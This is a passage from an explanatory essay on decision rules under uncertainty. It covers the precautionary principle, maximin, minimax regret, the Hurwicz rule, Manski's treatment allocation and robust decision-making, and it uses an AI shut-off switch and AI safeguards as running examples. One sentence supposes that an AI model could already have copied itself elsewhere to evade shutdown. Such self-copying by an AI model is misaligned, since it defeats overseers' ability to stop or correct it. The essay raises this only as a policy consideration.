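Gardiner thinks climate change and genetically modified crops both meet these conditions. Jon Elster made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear power examples now look badly out of date, which is a reason to be careful about adding AI to the list.

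The shut-off easily meets the second condition, because $1 million is a small sacrifice. But Gardiner's principle also requires a guaranteed minimum. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel restates Gardiner's conditions and explicitly requires the precaution to *assure* that the catastrophe will not happen. A switch that may fail cannot assure this, so Gardiner's principle does not apply to it.

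Without Gardiner's conditions, maximin rejects such measures. In the earlier example, maximin favoured the $20 smoke alarm because the alarm was sure to limit the damage from a fire. If the alarm might not wake anyone, the worst case is a loss of $50,020 with the alarm and $50,000 without it, so maximin rejects buying it. The same is true of any measure that costs something and might fail completely.

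Sven Ove Hansson has an example in which a lake is dying and nobody fully understands why. The authorities can add iron acetate, which would harm land animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks the treatment will save the lake, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the results are:

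| Choice | Treatment works | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

The worst case is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake untreated. Hansson accepts this and calls it the precautionary choice. Many people would find it strange to reject a treatment because it might fail. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke instead base the precautionary principle on minimax regret, which favours treating the lake. They show that minimax regret favours measures that may not work whenever the damage without them could be large enough. So people who agree that they should be cautious can still disagree about a cheap remedy that may not work.

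### The charge that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein's best-known objection is that the principle forbids action and inaction alike. In *Precautions & nature* he calls its strongest forms incoherent. These require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. But regulation creates possible risks of its own. A ban on genetically modified crops could deprive very poor people of cheap and nutritious food, so a strong rule would forbid both the crops and the ban. It would also require and forbid the AI shut-off, because a hacker might use the switch to disable models that hospitals depend on.

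Critics add that the weak versions are trivial, because hardly anyone insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. Steel calls the combined complaint, that the principle is either trivial or self-defeating, the dilemma objection.

The charge that the weak version is trivial is the easier one to answer. Companies and officials have often cited a lack of conclusive proof as a reason not to regulate, so a rule against that argument would have changed some decisions. Steel also takes the weak version to rule out methods that leave governments unable to decide when the science is uncertain, such as a cost-benefit analysis that cannot be done without probabilities.

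Defenders have several replies to the charge that the principle defeats itself. Randall argues that Sunstein attacks a version few people hold, in which any risk calls for precaution and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions apply only to serious harm, and many also have a plausibility threshold, so that nobody has to prepare for every imaginable disaster. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster lists some of the names for this threshold: Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement", Gardiner limits precaution to "realistic outcomes", and others borrow the legal term *de minimis*, for matters too small to concern the law.

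A threshold is useful but incomplete. Steel points out that a precaution's side effects may also be serious and plausible enough to pass the threshold, in which case the principle recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it. He rejects Per Sandin's suggestion that a precaution need only be judged against the danger it targets. Under that rule, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection would ignore the growth of resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a serious and plausible side effect, and he is right, since the public would still suffer from it.

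Steel's own solution is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides it into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means that governments should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

The rule "restrict anything that could possibly cause serious harm" is inconsistent, because officials would have to support a shut-off switch for AI models, since a model might cause serious harm, and also oppose it, since a hacked switch might too. They could instead adopt the rule "take precautions wherever there is a scientifically plausible route to catastrophe". If a hacked switch could disrupt hospitals for a day but could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, officials following this rule would support the switch without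 also having to oppose it. A permanent ban on advanced AI would be harder to justify under this rule, because some people would count the loss of future medicines as a catastrophe.

What the principle permits therefore depends largely on what counts as a catastrophe. Steel argues that climate change could be one but a carbon tax would not, since an effective tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1% to 3.5% by 2050. The review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that he gives no clear meaning to "catastrophic" and no way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This objection matters a great deal for bans and long pauses, but less for cheap measures, because few people would call the loss of $1 million a catastrophe.

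Efficiency is the harder requirement to meet for a measure that may not work. Taken alone, it would favour a warning sticker over a shut-off because stickers are cheaper. Steel avoids this by having officials first choose a safety target and define harm as a failure to meet it. They can then look for the cheapest measure that meets the target, but nobody knows whether the shut-off does. Steel adds that officials should not compare measures in a way that makes uncertainty a reason for continual delay. This comes closer than Principle 15 to accepting doubt about whether a remedy works. But limiting how long officials may compare measures doesn't require them to pick one for which they have no evidence. Steel's version permits the shut-off, and would require it only if there were some reason to think it would meet the target and nothing cheaper would.

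Officials could apply the plausibility threshold to remedies as well as dangers. If they act on a credible account of how a danger could arise, they could ask for an equally credible account of how the proposed measure would stop it. For a shutdown switch, an engineer might explain how it would cut power to the machines running the model and why the model could not already have copied itself elsewhere. This test would exclude measures whose only merit is a low price, without requiring proof that a measure would work.

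### Peterson's theorem

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, makes a more formal objection. He proved two theorems showing that the principle, as a rule for choosing between actions, conflicts with other conditions that a rational chooser should satisfy. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the more powerful of the two. It concerns a chooser who knows which outcomes are possible and roughly how likely they are, but has no exact probabilities. Some of the outcomes are "fatal", meaning bad enough to call for precaution. The theorem has four premises:

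- *Precaution.* If two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither of them negligibly unlikely, and one act is sufficiently more likely to do so, choose the other.
- *The Archimedean condition.* If a good outcome loses some of its likelihood to a less good but non-fatal one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for the loss.
- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, do not prefer the other.
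- *Total order.* The chooser can rank all the acts, and her ranking never runs in a circle.

Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all four. An example shows roughly where the conflict arises. Suppose one act offers equal 25% chances of +10, +5, −5 and −10, and that −10 is fatal. A second act offers a 15% chance of +10, a 35% chance of +5, a 35% chance of −5 and a 15% chance of −10. Switching to the second act moves ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5, which lowers the average outcome by 0.5, and ten from −10 to −5, which raises it by 0.5. Someone who trades off outcomes in this way finds the two acts equally good. But if a gap of ten percentage points is large enough to matter, the precaution premise requires her to prefer the second act, which contradicts her judgment that they are equally good.

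Boyer-Kassem accepts the proof but rejects three of its assumptions. First, the theorem requires a complete list of possible outcomes, but many people think precaution matters most when there isn't one. Before scientists discovered that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying the ozone layer, nobody would have listed that as a possible outcome of using them. Second, the Archimedean condition assumes that a large enough benefit can always compensate for some extra chance of disaster. People who believe in precaution often deny this, because they think some losses are too bad to trade against ordinary gains. Third, he denies that the first premise captures the principle, because it compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act.

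The second reply is persuasive up to a point, since a person who refuses to trade a risk of extinction for cheaper electricity may be wrong but has not contradicted herself. But Stewart's *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* has since extended the impossibility results to outcomes that people cannot compare, using a much weaker Archimedean condition and without requiring a complete ranking. Rejecting Peterson's original assumptions is therefore not enough to defend the principle as a decision rule. Peterson allows that it could still guide what people believe or set limits on how they decide. The results mostly do not affect Principle 15 as a rule about which arguments count.

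The theorem makes little difference to the decision about the shut-off switch. Even if the precaution premise were beyond dispute, it would apply only when one act is more likely than another to end in disaster. Nobody knows whether fitting the switch makes disaster less likely, so the premise can't be used to decide whether to fit it.

### Sunstein on unknown probabilities and AI

In his article on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein is more sympathetic to precaution than his paralysis objection might suggest. He uses "Knightian uncertainty" to mean ambiguity, where only the probabilities are unknown. He asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. He calls the uncertainty "bounded" if the probability lies within known limits, in which case a break-even calculation may be enough. He thinks unbounded uncertainty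 is rare in regulation, but that people now face some cases of it.

Sunstein defends the use of maximin in such cases against two standard criticisms. Many economists have said that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow it. He replies that this assumes the chooser has probabilities. Others say that probabilities are never unknown, because a person's choices reveal the odds she has in mind. Sunstein answers that he could infer odds from his two Labradors' choices in the same way, but the dogs would still face uncertainty.

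He is more worried about what maximin makes people give up. They should of course pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, but real precautions are seldom like that. Eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate what he calls extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He imagines a technology that would bring in $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst. Maximin would ban it, which makes little sense if society can easily absorb a $10 million loss. Society may also face many possible catastrophes. If it faced 1,000, it could spend all its money on the first and have nothing left for a less terrible hazard that was 90% likely to occur.

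Sunstein therefore recommends maximin mainly when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their best cases are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause very large losses. He also defends strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He writes that such measures would help people sleep at night, and accepts that some may prove unnecessary.

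That is a reasonable answer to doubt about the danger, but it assumes that the measures work. In his example, the dollar removes the risk. If it bought only a chance of removing the risk, people would have to ask how good the chance was and what else they could do with the money. His test for when to use maximin also depends on the measure working, because it requires one option to have a much better worst case. With an untested shut-off switch, the worst case is still a disaster that the switch fails to stop. If installing the switch reassured officials and they relaxed their other checks, the public would be less safe than before.

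## How should one choose when no probabilities can be given?

Maximin is one of several rules for choosing without exact probabilities, most of which statisticians and economists devised around 1950. The rules differ in how they treat the worst case, which matters when a safeguard may target the wrong danger.

Suppose AI systems might be safe, or might cause a disaster by one of two mechanisms. A disaster would cost 100. Measure 1 costs 10 and stops only mechanism 1, while measure 2 costs 10 and stops only mechanism 2. Assume for now that the government can adopt at most one of them. Its possible losses are:

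| Choice | No danger | Mechanism 1 | Mechanism 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Measure 1 | 10 | 10 | 110 |
| Measure 2 | 10 | 110 | 10 |

The choice would be easy if we had probabilities. Measure 1 costs 10 for certain and saves 100 if mechanism 1 is at work, so it has a higher expected value than doing nothing if the probability of mechanism 1 is above 10%. The probability of mechanism 2 doesn't affect that comparison, because measure 1 has no effect on mechanism 2.

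Under the principle of insufficient reason, a decision-maker who knows nothing about the probabilities treats every state as equally likely. On that assumption, doing nothing loses 67 on average and either measure loses 43. Sunstein objects that she has no more reason to think the probabilities equal than to think anything else. The answer also depends on how finely the decision-maker divides the possibilities. If she splits mechanism 2 into nine mechanisms, there are eleven states, mechanism 1 gets a probability of about 9%, and measure 1 is no longer worth taking.

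### Four rules

Write *L*(*a*, *s*) for the loss from option *a* in state *s*. In this notation, **maximin** is:

minimise *W*(*a*), where *W*(*a*) is the largest *L*(*a*, *s*) over all states *s*

The name "maximin" comes from problems stated in gains, where the chooser maximises the minimum gain. The mathematician Abraham Wald adapted the rule from John von Neumann's game theory. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that someone who follows the rule plays safe by treating nature as an opponent. In the table, the worst loss is 100 for doing nothing and 110 for either measure, so maximin favours doing nothing.

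**The Hurwicz rule** also takes account of the best case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed it in 1951. The chooser picks a number α between 0 and 1, her "coefficient of optimism", and uses it to average the two extremes:

minimise α × *m*(*a*) + (1 − α) × *W*(*a*), where *m*(*a*) is the smallest loss option *a* can produce

When α is 0, the Hurwicz rule is the same as maximin. Sunstein compares an option that yields 10 at best and −5 at worst with one that yields 15 at best and −6 at worst. Maximin picks the first because its worst case is one unit better, but the Hurwicz rule picks the second whenever α is above 1/6. The two safety measures, however, are worse than doing nothing by 10 no matter how optimistic the government is, because the weighted loss is 110 − 100α for either measure and 100 − 100α for doing nothing.

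**Minimax regret** is the work of the statistician Leonard Savage, who introduced it in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). In the same notation, it is:

minimise the largest value of *L*(*a*, *s*) − *B*(*s*) over all states, where *B*(*s*) is the smallest loss available in state *s*

According to *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023), minimax regret is appealing because an option with a small maximum regret is close to the best in every state. The smallest losses available in the table's three states are 0, 10 and 10. Doing nothing therefore has regrets of 0, 90 and 90, measure 1 has regrets of 10, 0 and 100, and measure 2 has regrets of 10, 100 and 0. The largest regret is 90 for doing nothing and 100 for either measure, so minimax regret also favours doing nothing.

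**Maxmin expected utility** is for people who know something about the probabilities but not enough to settle on one set. In *Abstract of Risk, Ambiguity, and The Savage Axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg shows why such a rule might be needed. He describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". They seem to think red more likely than black when making the first choice, but less likely when making the second. Ellsberg points out that none of the familiar rules, including minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule, fits this pattern.

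Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, give a rule that does. It is the rule followed by the cautious chooser whom free information could leave worse off. If *C* is the set of probability distributions she considers plausible, the rule is:

minimise the largest expected loss, Σ *p*(*s*) × *L*(*a*, *s*), over all distributions *p* in *C*

In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on red pays $33 on average whatever the mix, while a bet on black might never pay. A bet on "black or yellow" pays $67 on average, while a bet on "red or yellow" might average only $33. The rule therefore gives the choices people usually make. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived it from conditions on a person's preferences. One of these, which they call uncertainty aversion, is that someone who likes two options equally likes a mixture of them at least as much.

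Whether the rule favours either measure depends on what the government is unsure of. If *C* contains every possible distribution, the rule is the same as maximin and favours doing nothing. Suppose instead that each mechanism has a probability between 5% and 20%, and that both could be at the top of the range together. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of up to 40, while measure 1 has an expected loss of up to 10 + 20 = 30, so the rule favours adopting one of the measures. Now suppose everyone agrees that the chance of a disaster is 40%, but nobody knows how to divide it between the mechanisms. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 40, while measure 1 has an expected loss of up to 10 + 40 = 50, because the whole 40% may belong to mechanism 2. The rule therefore favours doing nothing. Under this rule, uncertainty about the size of the danger can strengthen the case for a cheap measure,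 while uncertainty about the mechanism weakens it.

The table below gives the scores, with lower ones better:

| Choice | Worst loss (maximin) | Hurwicz score, α = 0.5 | Largest regret | Average loss, states equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 50 | 90 | 67 |
| Measure 1 or measure 2 | 110 | 60 | 100 | 43 |

### Why cautious rules reject a cheap precaution

Rules designed for cautious people can rule out spending 10 to prevent a loss of 100, which seems odd. Maximin does so because the worst case is a disaster the measure doesn't prevent, and the measure adds its own cost to that loss. The smoke alarm that might not wake anyone fails maximin for the same reason.

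Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe this as a general weakness of maximin. If every option does badly in some disaster, a tiny difference between the options in that disaster can determine the choice, even if it means giving up large gains elsewhere. They see minimax regret as better on this point because it gives weight to states where the choice makes a large difference. Minimax regret doesn't help here, however, because measure 2 is also available. If mechanism 2 is at work, a government that bought measure 1 has a regret of 100 (the 90 it could have saved with measure 2, plus the 10 it wasted on measure 1), while a government that did nothing has a regret of only 90.

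Stopping more mechanisms would not change the result unless a measure stopped all of them. Suppose there were a hundred mechanisms and measure 1 stopped ninety-nine of them, while measure 2 stopped the last. Measure 1 would still lose 110 at worst and 10 at best, and its largest regret would still be 100. Doing nothing would be the best choice under maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how Hurwicz and Arrow arrived at rules that depend only on the best and worst results. They assumed that it makes no difference which states produce which results, and that merging two states with the same results changes nothing. Together these assumptions imply that ninety-nine good results count for no more than one, although each seems harmless if one knows nothing about the probabilities.

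Doing nothing has the highest expected value of the three options only if neither mechanism has a probability above 10%. Maximin is meant to protect people from disaster, but a government that follows it here acts like one that thinks each mechanism unlikely.

Wald's picture of nature as an opponent is more convincing for deliberate attacks than for accidents. A hacker might switch to mechanism 2 because the government has guarded against mechanism 1, but an accidental fault would not. Measure 1 may achieve very little against someone who looks for the unguarded route, and maximin correctly gives it no value in that case.

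The rules are also very sensitive to the list of states. If an official leaves mechanism 2 off the list, the worst loss with measure 1 falls from 110 to 10, and both maximin and minimax regret favour that measure. Anderson and Zachary argue that planners who use such rules often replace arbitrary probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They prove that when a planner is setting a single quantity, such as how much generating capacity to build, under fairly ordinary conditions no more than two of her scenarios determine the answer, even if she has studied twenty.

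This is a serious problem for AI policy because the list of mechanisms is open-ended. A critic can always think of another mechanism that a proposed measure would miss, and if the resulting disaster would be as bad as any other, maximin rejects the measure however little it costs. Decision theorists generally assume that the chooser can list every state, so these rules were not made for deep uncertainty. Robust decision-making instead searches many possible futures for the conditions in which a policy fails.

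### How the menu changes the answer

Suppose nobody had thought of measure 2. If mechanism 2 were at work, the government would lose at least 100, so measure 1 would have a regret of 10. That would be its largest regret, compared with 90 for doing nothing, so minimax regret would favour measure 1. Likewise, a government that had heard only of measure 2 would adopt it, but one that knew about both measures would adopt neither. The result was different for Hansson's dying lake because the authorities had only one treatment to consider.

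In another example, a rejected option changes the choice between the remaining two. An electricity planner doesn't know whether households will switch to hydrogen heating or to electric heat pumps. She can make a small upgrade to the network (A) or a large one (B). If households choose hydrogen, much of the spending is wasted. If they choose heat pumps, too small an upgrade causes shortages. Later someone suggests making no upgrade (C).

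| Plan | Loss with hydrogen | Loss with heat pumps | Largest regret, A and B only | Largest regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small upgrade | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B, large upgrade | 80 | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| C, no upgrade | 0 | 200 | – | 200 |

With only A and B available, a planner using minimax regret chooses B. Adding C, which has a regret of 200, lowers the smallest available loss under hydrogen from 30 to 0. This adds 30 to the regret of both A and B under hydrogen. B's largest regret rises from 50 to 80, while A's stays at 60 because its largest regret occurs under heat pumps. The planner therefore switches from B to A when C is added, even though she rejects C. Under maximin, she chooses A with or without C.

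Decision theorists say that minimax regret violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the condition that an option nobody would choose should not affect the choice among the others. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that maxmin expected utility always satisfies this condition, because an option's score depends only on its own results.

The violation lets people manipulate decisions. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one in some scenario, someone can make minimax regret select it by adding another option with suitable costs. For instance, a supporter of measure 1 could propose a scheme that loses 110 unless mechanism 1 is at work, when it makes a profit of 5. The largest regret is then 105 for doing nothing, 100 for measure 1, 115 for measure 2 and 110 for the new scheme. Minimax regret therefore selects measure 1, although nothing about that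 measure has changed. This risk is practical because Britain's National Grid has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide each year which network projects to start. Companies that compete for such work have a reason to influence which options are considered.

Pairwise comparisons can also produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose three plans have losses of (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1) in three states. If the planner compares only the first two, the largest regret is 3 for the first and 2 for the second, so she prefers the second. By the same rule, she prefers the third to the second and the first to the third. An official who controls the order of the comparisons can therefore control the result.

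Defenders reply that the menu can change the choice only in limited ways. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that adding a dominated option, one that some other option matches or beats in every state, never alters a minimax regret choice. Shops sometimes display an overpriced model to make a similar one look like a bargain, but this would not sway someone who minimises regret. A new option can change the choice only if it beats every other option in at least one state. Such an option shows that the chooser could have done better in that state than anyone had realised, so on this view her regret ought to increase.

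Minimax regret also has a formal justification. Since Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951), researchers have compared these rules by the axioms they satisfy. Anderson and Zachary cite a set of eight axioms, due to Jörg Stoye, that only minimax regret satisfies. They also show that the menu problem is hard to remove, because any reasonably smooth regret-based rule that ignores irrelevant options is equivalent to maximizing expected value under some set of probabilities. Someone who wants to use regret without probabilities therefore has to accept that irrelevant options can affect the choice.

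The evidence that minimax regret performs better than maximin is modest. Anderson and Zachary tested both on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with costs drawn between 0 and 1. Maximin had an average cost of 0.343 and minimax regret 0.329, a difference of about 4%. Savage preferred minimax regret partly because someone who follows maximin may ignore even extensive information. But Sadler reports in *Minimax and the value of information* (2015) that Giovanni Parmigiani later argued that minimax regret has the same flaw.

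The defence does more to explain when the list of options matters than why it should. Plans A and B will cost customers the same whether or not plan C is on the list. A planner who expects an inquiry may care what else was on the list, and TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends Savage's rule for elected officials who may have to justify their decisions afterwards. That gives the official a reason to use the rule, but it isn't obviously a reason for the public to want her to. If she does use it, she should list every feasible option beforehand, including doing nothing, and say whether dropping any of them would change the result.

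### Manski on policies of unknown effectiveness

The economist Charles Manski has long defended minimax regret for choosing policies whose effects are uncertain. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, complains that analysts often pick one theory from several that fit the data equally well and make exact predictions from it. He would rather they report the range of results that the data and believable assumptions allow.

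Suppose 60% of patients receive a treatment and 80% of those recover. Nobody knows how the other 40% would have fared with the treatment. If everyone had received it, the recovery rate could have been anything from 48%, if none of the other patients had recovered, to 88%, if all of them had. Studying more patients in the same way would not narrow this range. An analyst can narrow it by assuming that the untreated patients are like the treated ones, but if doctors chose whom to treat, that assumption may well be false.

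Once analysts have such ranges, someone still has to choose a treatment. Suppose an old treatment cures 50 patients in every 100 and a new one cures between 30 and 90. Maximin favors the old treatment because its 50 cures exceed the new one's worst case of 30. Minimax regret compares how much each choice could lose relative to the alternative. Staying with the old treatment could mean 40 fewer cures, while switching could mean 20 fewer. Minimax regret therefore favors the new treatment, even though it may not work, because its possible benefit is larger than its possible harm.

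Manski's best-known result in this area concerns a planner who can give different treatments to different people. Suppose the old treatment cures 50 patients per hundred, the new one cures either 90 or 30, and a share *d* of patients get the new one. The planner's regret is the number of cures per hundred patients she loses by not giving everyone the better treatment. It is 40 × (1 − *d*) if the new treatment cures 90, and 20 × *d* if it cures 30. Raising *d* reduces the first figure and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *d* = 2/3. Her largest possible regret is then about 13 cures per hundred patients, compared with 20 if everyone gets the new treatment and 40 if everyone gets the old one.

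In general, if treatment A has an average result between *L*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>A</sub>, treatment B has one between *L*<sub>B</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub>, and either could be the better, the share that should get B is

(*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) / [(*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) + (*U*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>)]

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) adds that when there are two treatments and real doubt about which is better, minimax regret always recommends dividing people between them. Maximin still assigns everyone to the treatment with the better worst case.

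Manski contrasts this with the usual practice in medical research, where doctors keep the existing treatment unless a trial shows a statistically significant improvement. Researchers allow a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one. Manski sees no good reason to treat these errors so differently, or to ignore how much harm each would do. He measures the regret of a decision procedure as the probability of a mistake multiplied by the resulting loss. If the better treatment would cure 10 more patients in every 100, a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting it loses an average of 2 cures per 100 patients, while a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a treatment that is worse by the same amount loses half a cure. A regulator who demands statistical proof before adopting any safeguard has the same bias towards the status quo.

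Dividing the population also changes the answer for the two AI measures. Suppose the government requires half of all AI companies to adopt measure 1 and the other half to adopt measure 2. If the harm arises separately at each company, whichever mechanism is real causes only half the damage, and the total loss is 10 + 50 = 60, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The largest regret is 50, compared with 90 for doing nothing. Maximin and minimax regret both rank this division above doing nothing, although they rank each measure alone below it, because the division doesn't rely on a single guess about the mechanism.

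Tossing a coin to decide which measure all the companies must adopt is worse than dividing the companies between the two measures. If one of the mechanisms is at work, the average regret is 50 with either method, but the actual regret from the coin toss is either 0 or 100. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) studies a rule that averages the square of regret, so that large mistakes count for more. Under this rule, the coin toss scores 5,000 and the division scores 2,500. The paper finds that when the data contain no information about which of two treatments is better, the rule leads to giving each to half the population.

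Governments may find such a division hard to defend. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" often require a planner to treat everyone alike, and companies would probably object if their competitors faced an easier rule. Regulators could at least compare the two groups and learn which measure worked better, if the harm were common enough to show up in the data.

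The larger difficulty for AI is that Manski's setting assumes one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. This is roughly true of many medicines. It would also hold for AI systems that give their own users bad medical advice, where half the protection prevents about half the harm. The assumption fails if a single company's system could cause the whole disaster. Half the companies would then be exposed to whichever mechanism was at work, so the loss would be 110 in either case, and maximin and minimax regret would again favour doing nothing.

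## How does robust decision-making search for policies that hold up?

Robust decision-making is a method for finding policies that do acceptably well in many possible futures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it around 2000. With maximin and minimax regret, analysts choose from a fixed list of options based on extreme results. Analysts who use robust decision-making instead count how often a policy gives an acceptable result, find out what its failures have in common, and use what they learn to design a better policy.

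Counting the cases in which each policy gives an acceptable result favors the safeguard that costs 10 and stops ninety-nine of a hundred mechanisms, each of which would cause a loss of 100. The government would reject this safeguard under maximin and the Hurwicz rule, and also under minimax regret if it could instead buy a second measure, at the same price, that stopped only the remaining mechanism. If the government can accept a loss of up to 50, the safeguard gives an acceptable result when there is no danger or when any of those ninety-nine mechanisms is at work, while doing nothing does so only when there is no danger.

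### Starting with the plan instead of the forecast

In robust decision-making, analysts start with a proposed plan and search for the futures in which it would fail. People can then agree on a policy even if they disagree about the future. Traditionally, analysts forecast the future first and then recommend the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) call this "predict-then-act" in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. It works well when the forecast is accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Lempert (2025) makes the same argument about climate policy in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

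A dispute over terrorism insurance shows the difference. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, so Congress guaranteed to compensate insurers for very large losses. In 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after an attack.

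RAND's analysts could not predict how much compensation a future Congress would pay, so they tested levels from none to full. They ran their model on thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain quantities. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The guarantee saved taxpayers money over most of the range. The two agencies would have reached the same conclusion if they had assumed almost any other level of compensation. Congress renewed the guarantee, and Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are describing their own institute's work.

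### The steps of an analysis

The decision-makers and analysts begin by agreeing on four lists:

- the *levers*, which are the actions the decision-makers could take;
- the *uncertainties*, which are the facts outside their control that could change the result;
- the *relationships*, usually a computer model, that connect actions and uncertainties to results;
- the *measures of success*.

Suppose a government is considering an AI safeguard that costs 10. It does not know how much loss AI would cause without the safeguard, which could be anything from 0 to 100, or what share of that loss the safeguard would prevent, which could be anything from none to all. With the safeguard, the total loss is 10 plus whatever loss it fails to prevent. Officials decide they can accept a total loss of up to 50. They also consider a weaker measure that costs 5 and reliably prevents a quarter of any loss.

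The analysts then test each policy in many futures. Combining six levels of loss (0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100) with five levels of effectiveness (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%) gives 30 futures. Doing nothing is acceptable in 15 of them, the weaker measure in 20 and the safeguard in 23. Real studies often use hundreds or thousands of futures.

Analysts next look for what the failures have in common, a step called *scenario discovery*. The safeguard fails in seven futures. In six of them, AI would cause a loss of at least 60 and the safeguard prevents no more than a quarter of it. In the seventh, the loss would be 100 and the safeguard prevents half. Officials therefore need to know only whether the safeguard prevents well over a quarter of the loss, and this matters only if the danger is large. When there are dozens of uncertainties, nobody can see such patterns by eye, so analysts use statistical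 programs to find them.

The officials can now revise the plan to deal with its failures, perhaps by trying the safeguard at a few companies and preparing a stricter rule in case the safeguard does badly. The analysts test the revised plan against the same futures and look for new weaknesses. Finally, they show the officials the advantages and disadvantages of each version. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, quotes its developers as writing that it "does not determine the best strategy".

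### Info-gap theory

Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed from work on the reliability of machines, is closely related to robust decision-making. Its users start with a best estimate and ask how wrong it could be before the result became unacceptable. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* adds the question of whether a decision could take advantage of conditions that turn out better than expected.

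Suppose officials estimate that AI will cause a loss of 100 if they do nothing, and that they can again accept a total loss of 50. Measure A costs 30 and prevents 90% of the loss, while measure B costs 5 and prevents 70%. If the estimate is right, the total loss is 40 with A and 35 with B, so B looks better. But A remains acceptable until the loss from doing nothing reaches 200, and B only until it reaches 150. Info-gap theory favours A because the estimate can be further off before the total loss exceeds 50.

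Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this *robust satisficing*. The chooser decides what would be good enough, then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances. They propose it as a standard of rational choice for when people cannot sensibly try to maximise expected value.

The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory at length. In *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he argues that its measure of robustness is a simple case of maximin. He quotes Ben-Haim's reply that users of a worst-case method must first say how wrong the model could be, while users of info-gap theory never have to. Both can be right, since people can use the same mathematics to answer different questions.

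Sniedovich's other objection is more damaging. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* argues that the theory can handle only small departures from the estimate, which makes it the wrong tool when people know very little. In the example, measure A's ability to cope with twice the estimated loss is reassuring if the estimate of 100 came from a long record of similar accidents. If someone guessed it, the true loss could as easily be 1,000. Info-gap theory is therefore better suited to a filter that engineers have tested against known attacks than to a disaster whose mechanism nobody has identified.

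### A water plan in California

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region of southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on raising groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, and did not consider climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND helped the agency test the plan in 2007.

The analysts built a computer model of the region's water supply and tested the plan in 200 possible futures, each extending to 2030. The futures differed in the climate, the price of imported water, the use of water-saving technology and how well the agency met its targets. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed by that standard in nearly 120 of the 200 futures.

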